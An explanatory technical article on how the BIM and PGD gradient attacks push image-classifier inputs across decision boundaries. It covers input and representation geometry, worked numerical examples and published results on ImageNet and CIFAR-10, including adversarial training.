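# How BIM and PGD Attacks Move Examples Across Class Boundaries

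## Class regions, decision boundaries and representations

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) are two widely used ways of producing adversarial examples. Both are gradient attacks, which use the classifier's derivatives to choose the alteration, and both build it up in small steps. Geometrically, the picture is a point in a space where the labels occupy regions, and its label changes when the point crosses from one label's region into another's.

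### From image to label

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. Treating each number as a coordinate makes the picture a single point in a 3,072-dimensional space, called the input space. ImageNet is a much larger collection, and its usual benchmark has 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 by 224 pixels, its pictures are points in a space of 150,528 dimensions.

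The network processes this point in layers. A typical layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The layer's output is the image's representation at that layer. The last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer, matters most here, so "representation" on its own means the list of numbers that layer produces. *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Karimi, Derr and Tang, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which the representation is much shorter than the image and a single layer with no non-linear function turns it into one score per class.

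These raw scores are the logits. If z(x) is the representation of image x, the logit of class i is

f_i(x) = w_i · z(x) + b_i,

where w_i is a list of weights for that class and b_i a constant. The softmax function then converts logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 5 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 1 for "truck" become probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the label is simply the class with the highest logit.

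Classifiers are usually trained with the cross-entropy loss, which measures how wrong the output is. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.14 if the picture really shows a dog and 2.14 if it shows a cat. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss, whereas a gradient attack typically keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it.

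The label changes when the margin, the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, falls below zero. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, use the same quantity with its sign reversed as their condition for misclassification. The loss alone does not show exactly when the label changes, because the loss at that point depends on how probability is spread across the other classes. If only one other class has a significant probability, the label changes at a loss of about 0.69, where both classes have probability one half, but if nine other classes have equal logits just below that of the true class, the loss can approach 2.30 while the label is still correct.

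### Class regions and decision boundaries

The class region of "dog" is the set of all points that the classifier labels "dog", the vast majority of which look like nothing to a person. Together, the class regions fill the space. *Partition of Unity Neural Networks for Interpretable Classification with Explicit Class Regions* (2026) describes an ideal classifier by functions that equal one inside a region and zero outside it. These functions jump at the region's edge, whereas softmax probabilities change smoothly there, so an attacker can follow their slope well before the label changes.

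Between classes i and j, the boundary is the set of points where their logits are equal:

B_ij = {x : f_i(x) = f_j(x)}.

Paiton and colleagues use this definition, but it needs qualifying when there are more than two classes. Crossing B_ij changes the label only where i and j are the two highest-scoring classes, because elsewhere a third class has a higher logit than both. The decision boundary therefore consists of the parts of the pairwise boundaries where the two highest scores are equal.

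A third class often lies between two images of different classes. Karimi and colleagues looked for boundary points by repeatedly halving the line between images of two classes until the probabilities of the two classes differed by less than 0.0001. The search fails if a midpoint falls in a third class. With randomly paired training images, it succeeded for 79% of pairs on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but for only 12% on a CIFAR-10 network. Success on CIFAR-10 rose to 71% when the search started from altered images that already lay close to the boundary on either side.

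### The same boundary in two spaces

Everything between the representation and the logits is linear, and this has a strong consequence. Setting f_i equal to f_j gives

(w_i − w_j) · z + (b_i − b_j) = 0,

which is the equation of a flat sheet, or hyperplane, in representation space. The straight-line distance from a representation to that sheet is the difference between the two logits divided by the length of w_i − w_j. (The class with the second-highest logit is thus not always the one whose boundary is nearest, because the lengths differ from pair to pair.)

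The class regions in this space are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points of a region stays inside it. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues prove this in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2023). If two representations both receive label i, then at any point on the line between them, each logit is a weighted average of its values at the two ends, with the same weights for every class. Class i has the highest logit at both ends, so it also has the highest logit at every point between them. A straight path in representation space that leaves a class region therefore can never re-enter it. The result applies to the labels the classifier gives, so the representations of all real dogs, including those it misclassifies, need not form a convex set.

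An image lies on the decision boundary in input space exactly when its representation lies on the flat boundary in representation space, so a crossing happens at the same moment in both spaces. The boundary in input space need not be flat, because the earlier layers are not linear. For example, suppose a network takes two input values, x1 and x2, and four ReLU units output the positive parts of x1, −x1, x2 and −x2. The last layer chooses class B if the four outputs add up to more than 1, and class A otherwise. The boundary is flat in the four-dimensional representation space because it contains only points whose coordinates sum to 1. In the input plane, it is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). A straight line from the input (2, 0) to the input (−2, 0) therefore starts in B, passes through A and ends in B.

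The representations of those two inputs are (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), and the straight line between these representations stays inside B. No input can produce its midpoint, (1, 1, 0, 0), because x1 and −x1 cannot both be positive. Class regions are convex in the representation space as a whole, but images reach only part of that space, so a straight line between two representations may pass through points that no image produces. A straight line between two images also usually becomes a bent path in representation space.

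In a ReLU network, each class region in input space is a union of polyhedra, as the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains. The boundary therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at angles, as in the diamond, but a real network has far more of them. Such a union need not be convex, and two layers are enough to produce a region in separate parts. For trained networks, however, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports empirical evidence that the regions are connected, meaning that a continuous path inside the region joins any two points with the same label. It also reports that near natural images the boundary is flat in most directions and curved in only a few.

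### Measuring the size of a change

An attack adds a list of changes, δ, to an image's pixel values, and researchers mostly measure the size of δ in one of two ways. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single value. The L2 size is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Either measure can define a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest size δ may have. An L∞ budget allows every point in a cube centered on the image with sides of length 2ε, while an L2 budget allows every point in a ball of radius ε. The altered values must also stay within the valid range for pixels.

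L2 and L∞ can rank the same changes in opposite orders. Moving every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, a common L∞ budget, gives an L2 size of about 1.74. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives a smaller L2 size of 1 but an L∞ size about 32 times as large. L∞ matters partly because digital images have limited precision. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) point out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that ordinary images store 8 bits per value and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A sensible classifier should not change its answer when every change is smaller than that.

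### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that changes about this small do alter deep networks' answers. They searched for the smallest alteration that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and for every network and image they studied, they found one that was hard to see. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, labelled a series of unrelated pictures "ostrich" after distortions averaging 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale.

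On three small MNIST networks, adversarial alterations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel produced an error rate of 100%. Gaussian noise of the same size produced error rates of 2.2% to 2.6%, only slightly above the 2.0% to 2.1% on clean images. In another test, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole pixel range, left the digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

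Adversarial changes move a score further than random changes of the same size because of their direction. Goodfellow and colleagues show this for a single linear score. If each of n inputs changes by ε, with the same sign as its weight, the score rises by εn times the average size of a weight. The effects of random changes mostly cancel. With 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and changes of 1/255, the aligned change moves the score by about 5.9. Random signs typically move it by about 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or roughly 390.

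Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended this kind of result to non-linear networks. They proved that if the boundaries between pairs of classes are nearly flat, a step in a random direction must be on the order of √d times as long as the shortest successful step, where d is the number of input values. This factor is around 400 for an ImageNet network. An attacker restricted to a randomly chosen hundredth of the dimensions can still do much better than a random step, and should need a change only ten times the minimum. In four trained networks, the measured averages came within 10% of that prediction.

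Later work on boundaries fits this account. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows that the boundary is far from an image in two-dimensional slices taken through it along random directions. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) concludes that the boundary is close in a "few" directions and farther away in most, though "few" is relative to a space with thousands of dimensions. Paiton and colleagues found the boundary close to the image throughout large continuous subspaces, and they reject Szegedy and colleagues' earlier view that adversarial examples are rare pockets scattered through the input space.

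### Small changes that grow through the layers

Distances in input space and representation space can differ. Two photographs of one object from different angles can be far apart in pixel values and still have similar representations, and a good classifier depends on this. Adversarial examples show the opposite mismatch, where a small change in pixel values produces a large change in representation. Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how much each of AlexNet's eight weighted layers could enlarge a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. They noted that this product is only an upper limit and isn't evidence that changes actually grow, but it does allow for very large growth.

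In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) measured how attacks on ImageNet pictures changed the representation at each layer of Inception v3. They divided the change by the size of the clean representation. This relative change grew through the layers and ended far above the level that random noise reached. They also trained a filter to remove the attack from the pixels. Against attacks with an L∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the filter cut the pixel difference from 0.044 to 0.016, but accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers, and at the top layer it was almost as large as without the filter.

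The difference between a clean image and its attacked copy seems to grow unevenly across layers. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) compared clean images with altered copies across 12 combinations of dataset and network. They measured how much the difference grew from each layer to the next, correcting for the number of values in each layer, and used harmless transformations of the image to set the normal range for each transition. At least one transition exceeded that range in 87.5% of attacked pairs, compared with 3.6% of harmless pairs. On average, the largest jump made up about 70% of the summed growth ratios.

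## The basic iterative method on ImageNet

Training a network requires the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight, which backpropagation computes. Backpropagation can also compute the derivative with respect to every pixel value. The list of these pixel derivatives is the gradient of the loss at the image, written ∇J(x, y) for an image x with true class y. A positive entry means that raising that pixel value raises the loss, and a negative entry means that lowering it does.

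### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues used this gradient in the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes an image in a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

The sign function replaces each positive entry with 1 and each negative entry with −1, so every pixel value with a non-zero derivative moves up or down by the full budget ε. In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", changes of 0.007 caused GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, to label a photograph "gibbon" instead of "panda". On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, one of the paper's networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

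Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which other papers also call iterative FGSM. It takes many small steps and computes a new gradient before each one. The path starts at the clean image, x_0 = x, and continues with

x_(N+1) = Clip{ x_N + α · sign(∇J(x_N, y)) },

where α is the step size. The clipping operation checks every pixel value after every step. If a value has moved more than ε from its clean value, the operation sets it back to that limit, and it also keeps all values between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel value that starts at 100 can therefore move anywhere between 92 and 108, while one that starts at 250 can only move between 242 and 255.

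Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. They took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8, 20 for ε = 16 and 36 for ε = 32. They chose this rule of thumb to let the image reach the ε limit with a reasonable amount of computation. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the limit in ε steps. Each step in the opposite direction adds two to that number, because a later step has to undo it, so the four extra steps at ε = 16 allow for only two reversals. Some pixel values reverse more often or settle inside the limit, and the attacked image then doesn't end at a corner of the cube of allowed points, as it normally would under FGSM.

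As originally defined, BIM runs for a fixed number of steps, even if the predicted label changes along the way. In a successful attack, the later steps usually move the example deeper into the region of a wrong class. The attack can also fail, because its formula is designed to increase the loss and doesn't depend on whether the label has changed. Projected gradient descent repeats the same kind of step, usually from a random starting point.

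### Why the step uses only signs

Over a short enough distance, the loss is nearly a linear function of the pixel values. If g is the gradient and δ the list of changes, the loss then rises by about

g · δ = g_1 δ_1 + g_2 δ_2 + … + g_n δ_n.

An L∞ limit of α allows each δ_i to take any value between −α and α, independently of the others. The term g_i δ_i is therefore largest when δ_i has size α and the same sign as g_i, which makes the term α|g_i|. Choosing every δ_i this way maximizes all the terms at once, so the total rise is α‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) states the same result for optimization in general: sign descent is steepest descent when distance means the largest change to any coordinate.

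The best step depends on which norm limits the perturbation. Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel value leaves less room to change the others, so the best step is proportional to the gradient and changes the values with the largest derivatives most. Under an L∞ limit, a pixel value with a tiny derivative moves as far as one with a huge derivative, because moving it less would not let the others move more.

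Taking signs also makes the step length independent of the classifier's confidence. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin multiplied by minus the probability of the wrong class. At a margin of 10, that probability is about 0.000045, roughly 11,000 times smaller than at the boundary. A step proportional to the raw gradient would barely move such an image, but a sign step covers the full distance α unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

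### The crossing condition for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier with two classes, the sign step gives an exact rule for when the label changes. Let the margin be F(x) = w · x + b, where w is the weight list of the true class minus that of the other class. The loss rises as F falls, so each step subtracts α · sign(w) from the image. Since w · sign(w) = ‖w‖₁, the new margin is

F(x − α · sign(w)) = F(x) − α‖w‖₁.

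Every step lowers the margin by the same amount. The total movement of any pixel value cannot exceed ε, so the lowest margin within the budget is F(x) − ε‖w‖₁, provided that no value runs into the end of the pixel range. The image can cross the boundary only if

ε > F(x) / ‖w‖₁.

Against a linear classifier, no other attack with the same L∞ budget can do better, because the sign step is the best one at every point. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25.

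Take a classifier with two inputs and the margin F = 3x₁ − x₂. The weights are 3 and −1, so ‖w‖₁ = 4, and a step of α = 0.1 lowers the first input by 0.1, raises the second by 0.1 and reduces the margin by 0.4. From the starting point (0.5, 0.1), the path is:

| Steps taken | Input | Margin F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.4 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.6 |
| 3 | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 |
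| 4 | (0.1, 0.5) | −0.2 |

The label changes during the fourth step, when the path meets the boundary at (0.15, 0.45). Each input has then moved by 0.35, which matches the limit of 1.4/4 = 0.35 from the crossing condition. With a budget of 0.3, clipping stops the path at (0.2, 0.4), where the margin is 0.2, and further steps have no effect.

The closest boundary point in straight-line distance is (0.08, 0.24), at 0.44, compared with 0.49 for (0.15, 0.45). But reaching it means changing the first input by 0.42, which exceeds an L∞ budget of 0.35.

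FGSM with ε = 0.4 goes from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.5) in one step, and BIM reaches the same point in four, so small steps gain nothing on a linear classifier with two classes. With more classes, they can matter even if all the logits are linear. The loss gradient is then a sum of the weight differences between the true class and each other class, each scaled by that other class's current probability. As the image moves, those probabilities change, and the path can turn towards a class that was less likely at the start. Goodfellow and colleagues note that a single change usually can't align with the weights of every class at once.

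### Why many pixels make a small budget enough

The crossing condition depends on the number of pixels through ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values. For n inputs whose weights have an average absolute value of m, this sum is nm, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation for a linear score. The smallest successful budget is therefore F/(nm), which halves when n doubles and m stays fixed.

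Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, pointed out that in practice m shrinks as n grows, because network designers normally give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights to keep its output a similar size. The typical weight scales like 1/√n, so the effect of an L∞ attack grows like √n instead of n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for common network types before training. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after training, though stronger regularization (penalties that keep the gradients small) weakened it.

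Suppose the margin is 5 and the weights have an average size of 1/√n, so that ‖w‖₁ = √n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, crossing the boundary requires changing each value by about 0.09, or 23 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. For an ImageNet image with 150,528 values, the required change is about 0.013, or just over 3 steps, which most people wouldn't notice.

### When the gradient changes along the way

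Real networks aren't linear, and the best direction at the clean image may not be the best one a short distance away. Two inputs and one ReLU unit are enough to show this. Let the margin be

F = 0.5 − x₁ + 0.5x₂ − max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.05),

where x₁ and x₂ measure changes from the clean image, so that the start is (0, 0) and negative values are allowed. The budget is ε = 0.2. At the start the ReLU unit is off, because 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.05 is negative, and the margin is 0.5. Raising x₁ lowers the margin, and so does lowering x₂.

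FGSM moves the full budget in the direction of these two signs and lands on (0.2, −0.2), where the margin is 0.05 and the label is still correct. BIM with α = 0.1 starts in the same direction and reaches (0.1, −0.1), where the margin is 0.30. The ReLU is now on, which changes the gradient. Increasing x₂ by 1 would add 0.5 to the margin through the linear part but subtract 1 through the ReLU, so the attack should now raise x₂ instead of lowering it. The second step reaches (0.2, 0), where the margin is −0.05 and the label is wrong.

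If BIM continues, clipping holds x₁ at its limit of 0.2 while x₂ keeps rising. Two more steps bring the path to (0.2, 0.2), where the margin is −0.15, the lowest value within the budget. The misclassified points form a thin triangle along the right edge of the allowed square, with corners at (0.2, −0.1), (0.2, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.2). The triangle covers less than 5% of the square, and FGSM's single step ends just below it.

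The two attacks look different in the network's representation. The last layer receives two numbers, u = −x₁ + 0.5x₂ and h = max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.05), and the margin is F = 0.5 + u − h. The decision boundary is therefore the straight line h = u + 0.5, and the network correctly classifies points below it.

| Point | Input | u | h | Height of the boundary at this u | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
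| FGSM | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| BIM, first step | (0.1, −0.1) | −0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| BIM, second step | (0.2, 0) | −0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | −0.05 |

FGSM's path is straight in the input plane but bends here. It first runs left along the u axis to (−0.075, 0), while the ReLU unit is off, and then slopes gently upwards until it ends 0.05 below the boundary. BIM follows the same path to (−0.15, 0.05). Its second step raises both inputs, which increases h by 0.3 and hardly changes u, so the path climbs almost vertically and crosses the boundary.

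How soon the path turns depends on the step size. With α = 0.2, BIM's first step is the same as FGSM's. With very small steps, the path in this example would turn at about (0.05, −0.05), as soon as the ReLU unit switched on, and cross near (0.17, 0.07). *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) plots such paths for a small neural network with two inputs, also with a budget of 0.2, using step sizes of 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001. It proves that, under certain conditions, the paths approach a continuous curve as the step size shrinks to zero, and that the loss rises along this curve as fast as the limit on its speed allows. Different sequences of shrinking steps may approach different curves. BIM with a finite step size approximates such a curve, and FGSM is the crudest approximation because it takes only one step.

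### The 2016 experiment

Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on Inception v3, one of the stronger ImageNet classifiers of the time. They used budgets from ε = 2 to ε = 128 on the 0-to-255 scale and attacked all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which is separate from the training set. They measured top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is the true one, and top-5 accuracy, the share whose true class is among the five highest.

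Even with the smallest budget, FGSM cut top-1 accuracy in half and top-5 accuracy by about 40%. Accuracy stayed at about the same level up to ε = 32, then slowly dropped to almost zero at ε = 128, where the changes made the pictures unrecognizable to people. BIM produced more errors than FGSM for budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not make it more effective. Its changes were also finer and left the picture recognizable at budgets where FGSM's did not.

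The paper gives these results as a graph. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, published exact figures for the same attacks later that year, again on Inception v3 and the 50,000 validation images:

| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under BIM | Accuracy under the least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.7% | 31.4% | 23.3% |
| 4 | 39.0% | 28.1% | 5.5% |
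| 8 | 37.9% | 26.4% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 36.7% | 25.9% | 0.7% |

The FGSM column comes from a separate training run. Its accuracy on clean images was 76.8%, compared with 78.3% for the other two, so small differences between the columns mean little. BIM's lead of roughly ten percentage points is too large to come from the difference in training runs.

The FGSM column is hard to reconcile with a linear classifier. In a linear model with two classes, eight times the budget lowers the margin by eight times as much. A budget of 2 changed about half of the correct labels, so a budget of 16 should have changed most of the rest, but accuracy fell by only four more points. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) even found that FGSM's success rate on Inception v3 fell at large budgets, which they attributed to the linearity assumption failing over long distances.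 Recomputing the gradient addresses this weakness.

### Aiming at the least likely class

The last column of the table is for a targeted attack that Kurakin and colleagues introduced together with BIM. FGSM and BIM are untargeted, meaning they push an image away from its true class without choosing which class it ends up in. That causes few problems with ten very different classes, but many ImageNet classes barely differ, so an untargeted attack may only swap one breed of sled dog for another. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of confusing Siberian huskies with Alaskan malamutes, an easy mistake that does little harm.

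The iterative least-likely-class method starts by finding the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the clean image, y_LL. For a good classifier this is usually something quite unlike the true class, such as an airplane for a picture of a dog. The attack then repeats

x_(N+1) = Clip{ x_N − α · sign(∇J(x_N, y_LL)) },

with the same step size and number of steps as BIM. The minus sign means that each step lowers the loss for the chosen class, which raises its probability. The image may pass through other classes on the way.

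This attack left far fewer correct labels than BIM at every budget in the table, even though it aims at a more distant class. The figures measure only how often the network still gave the true label, so an image that left its own class without reaching the chosen one also counts as a success for the attack.

The comparison also helps to explain BIM's failures. At ε = 16, BIM left 25.9% of the images with the correct label, while the least-likely-class method left only 0.7% on the same network. Nearly all the images that BIM failed on must therefore have had misclassified points within the budget, but BIM's path did not reach those points.

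Under BIM, top-5 accuracy at this budget was 28.8%, only 2.9 points above top-1 accuracy. So BIM generally either left the true class on top or pushed it out of the top five. One possible reason is rounding. If a network is so confident in the true class that the computer rounds its probability to 1, the gradient of BIM's loss may round to zero, leaving the image unchanged. The loss for the least likely class is largest in that situation, so its gradient remains usable.

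Later work removed the gap, whatever its cause. Dong and colleagues attacked 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly, with ε = 16 and ten steps. FGSM changed the label of 72.3% of them, and BIM changed the label of every one. On three other ImageNet networks, BIM succeeded on 98.6% to 99.9% of images, compared with 55.3% to 72.9% for FGSM. The accuracy of about 26% that remained in 2016 was therefore not a limit of the method. Goyal and Chaudhari (2026) reran the attacks on 1,000 images in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack* and measured an accuracy of 35.6% under FGSM and 2.5% under BIM on Inception v3. They give neither the budget nor the step size, so their figures only confirm that BIM is the stronger attack.

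### Boundaries that stop one step but not many

In their second paper, Kurakin and colleagues also trained a network to resist one-step attacks. They used adversarial training, which adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data, and generated those images with a one-step version of the least-likely-class method. Under that attack with ε = 16, the trained network classified 73.9% of images correctly, close to its 77.6% on clean images. An ordinary network classified 29.5% correctly under the same attack.

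Almost all of this gain disappeared under iterative attacks. Accuracy was 23.2% under BIM, slightly lower than the ordinary network's 25.9%, and 1.5% under the iterative least-likely-class method. Similarly, in the small example with one ReLU unit, the point that a single step reaches keeps its correct label, while other points within the same budget are misclassified.

After training on FGSM images, the network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, with 87.0% against 76.6% at ε = 16. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to each image, and using a single step makes that change very regular. Kurakin and colleagues believe the network learned to identify the label from the change. They call this label leaking, and it disappeared when they used an iterative attack.

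### Crossings that do not last

BIM fools the network it attacks more often than FGSM does, but its images are less likely to fool another network because their crossings depend more closely on the attacked network's exact boundaries. Kurakin and colleagues took attacked images that fooled one copy of Inception v3 and gave them to a second copy, trained separately from a different random start. With ε = 16, the second copy also misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of the BIM images and only 13% of the least-likely-class images.

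Dong and colleagues similarly found that the more steps BIM took against Inception v3, up to ten, the less often the resulting images fooled other networks. They then replaced the current gradient in each step with a running total of the gradients. This technique, called momentum, makes the direction of successive steps more stable. The new attack still fooled Inception v3 every time, and its success rate on a different network, Inception v4, rose from 22.8% to 48.8%.

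Even for the same network, a small disturbance can move an attacked image back into its true class. In their first paper, Kurakin and colleagues printed attacked images, photographed them with a phone and classified the photographs. For one test, they used only images that the network had classified correctly when clean and incorrectly after the attack, with a probability of at least 0.8 for the wrong class. At ε = 16, printing and photographing restored the correct label for 5.1% of the FGSM images, 60.0% of the BIM images and 87.5% of the least-likely-class images.

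High confidence in the wrong class did not make BIM images keep their wrong labels more reliably. The correct label came back less often, in 40.4% of cases, among BIM images chosen at random without the confidence requirement. Each test used only 102 images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the three attacks ranked in the same order in both tests. Among digital changes to the images, adjusting brightness or contrast restored fewer than 5% of the labels that FGSM and BIM had changed, whereas blurring, added noise and JPEG compression could restore 80% to 90% of those that the iterative attacks had changed.

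## PGD from 100,000 starting points

BIM follows a single path from each image. If the model still classifies the image correctly at the end, either there are no misclassified points within the perturbation budget or the path missed them. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined this by defining what an attack should compute, then searching for it from many starting points.

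### The attack as a maximization problem

For an image x with true class y, the ideal attack solves

max J(x + δ, y) over all δ in S,

where J is the loss and S is the set of allowed changes. FGSM and BIM are both approximate ways of finding this maximum. The standard method for such problems is projected gradient descent (PGD), here applied to the negative of the loss, so that the loss itself goes up. Each step is

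x_(N+1) = Π( x_N + α · sign(∇J(x_N, y)) ).

The projection Π returns the nearest allowed point whenever a step leaves the allowed set. Under an L∞ budget, this is the same as BIM's clipping, which resets any pixel value that has changed by more than ε to its limit. Under an L2 budget, the projection shortens the whole change to length ε and keeps its direction. With ε = 1, for example, a change of (1.2, 0.9) becomes (1, 0.9) under L∞ and (0.8, 0.6) under L2. L2 attacks also usually step along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of using its sign.

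For an L∞ budget, PGD uses the same formula as BIM but usually starts at a random point in the cube of allowed points. It can also restart, repeating the whole run from a new random point. The attack succeeds if any run changes the label.

A classifier with one input shows why this helps. Let x be the change from the clean value, with a budget of 1, and let the margin be

F = 1 − 0.5 · max(0, x + 0.2) − 2 · max(0, −x − 0.2).

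At the clean input, F is 0.9 and falls as x rises, so BIM moves right. It stops at x = 1, where F is 0.4 and the label is still correct. But every point below −0.7 is misclassified. With small steps, any run that starts below −0.2 moves left into that region, and 40% of random starts are below −0.2. The chance that ten random starts all fall outside that range is 0.6%.

Papers use the name PGD loosely. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley et al., 2022) defines it as BIM with one random perturbation at the beginning. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) also uses the name for runs that begin at the clean image, which are BIM. The difference matters when measuring a path because, with a budget of 8/255, a random start is already at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from a CIFAR-10 image, while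 the corners of the cube of allowed perturbations are at 1.74.

### Training against the attack

Mądry and colleagues placed the attack inside the training problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max J(x + δ, y) over all δ in S ],

where θ stands for the network's weights and the average runs over the training data. The inner problem looks for the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer problem looks for weights that keep the loss low even then. If the inner maximum were small enough for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed.

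For each batch of images, adversarial training holds the weights fixed and runs PGD from random starts. It then holds the attacked images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Danskin's theorem justifies the second step if the loss is smooth and PGD has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for a ReLU network, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images still fell steadily.

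On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Their larger network gave these accuracies:

| Training images | Clean test images | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Attacked with FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Attacked with PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network in the middle row shows the same label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues saw on ImageNet, and its training gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD images did protect the network, but it lowered clean accuracy by about eight percentage points. It also required a large network, since very small ones trained this way gave every image the same label.

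PGD can find a misclassified point, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists. Accuracy under PGD is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the best possible attack, and the method's value depends on how close PGD comes to the true maximum.

### Where the runs end

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD repeatedly on the same images, using both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. In sets of 20 runs from different random starts, the loss rose in a similar way each time and levelled off after a few steps. The loss curves were especially close together on CIFAR-10.

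*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* describes PGD attacks on five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each image was attacked from 100,000 random starting points, and every run continued until its loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no outliers. They were much lower on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones.

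The runs did not all end at the same point, however. The distances between end points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the cube, about 1.42 for CIFAR-10. The angles between them were close to 90°, as expected for unrelated directions, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are usually within two degrees of a right angle.

The end points may still have something in common, since two changes of equal length at an angle of 85° can share a component with 30% of that length. A change aligned with the gradient moves a score much further than a random one, so this component could account for much of the change in score. But it can't simply be the gradient at the clean image, because some of the adversarial changes pointed partly against that gradient. Moving from the clean image in a straight line along one of these changes would at first reduce the loss.

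On the straight line between two end points, the loss was lowest in the middle, where it was down by a constant factor. It was still considerably higher there than at a random point in the cube. Whether the label becomes correct again along the line depends on how deep this dip is.

On a network that PGD can fool, a single image can leave its class region in many ways within the same small perturbation budget, and the random start helps determine which one PGD takes. The final loss is a poor guide to which one it took, because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class. Two runs can end with equal losses in the regions of different wrong classes.

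### The conjecture that PGD is universal

Because the final losses were so concentrated, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find much higher losses than PGD. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. If they were right, a network trained to resist PGD would resist all first-order attacks.

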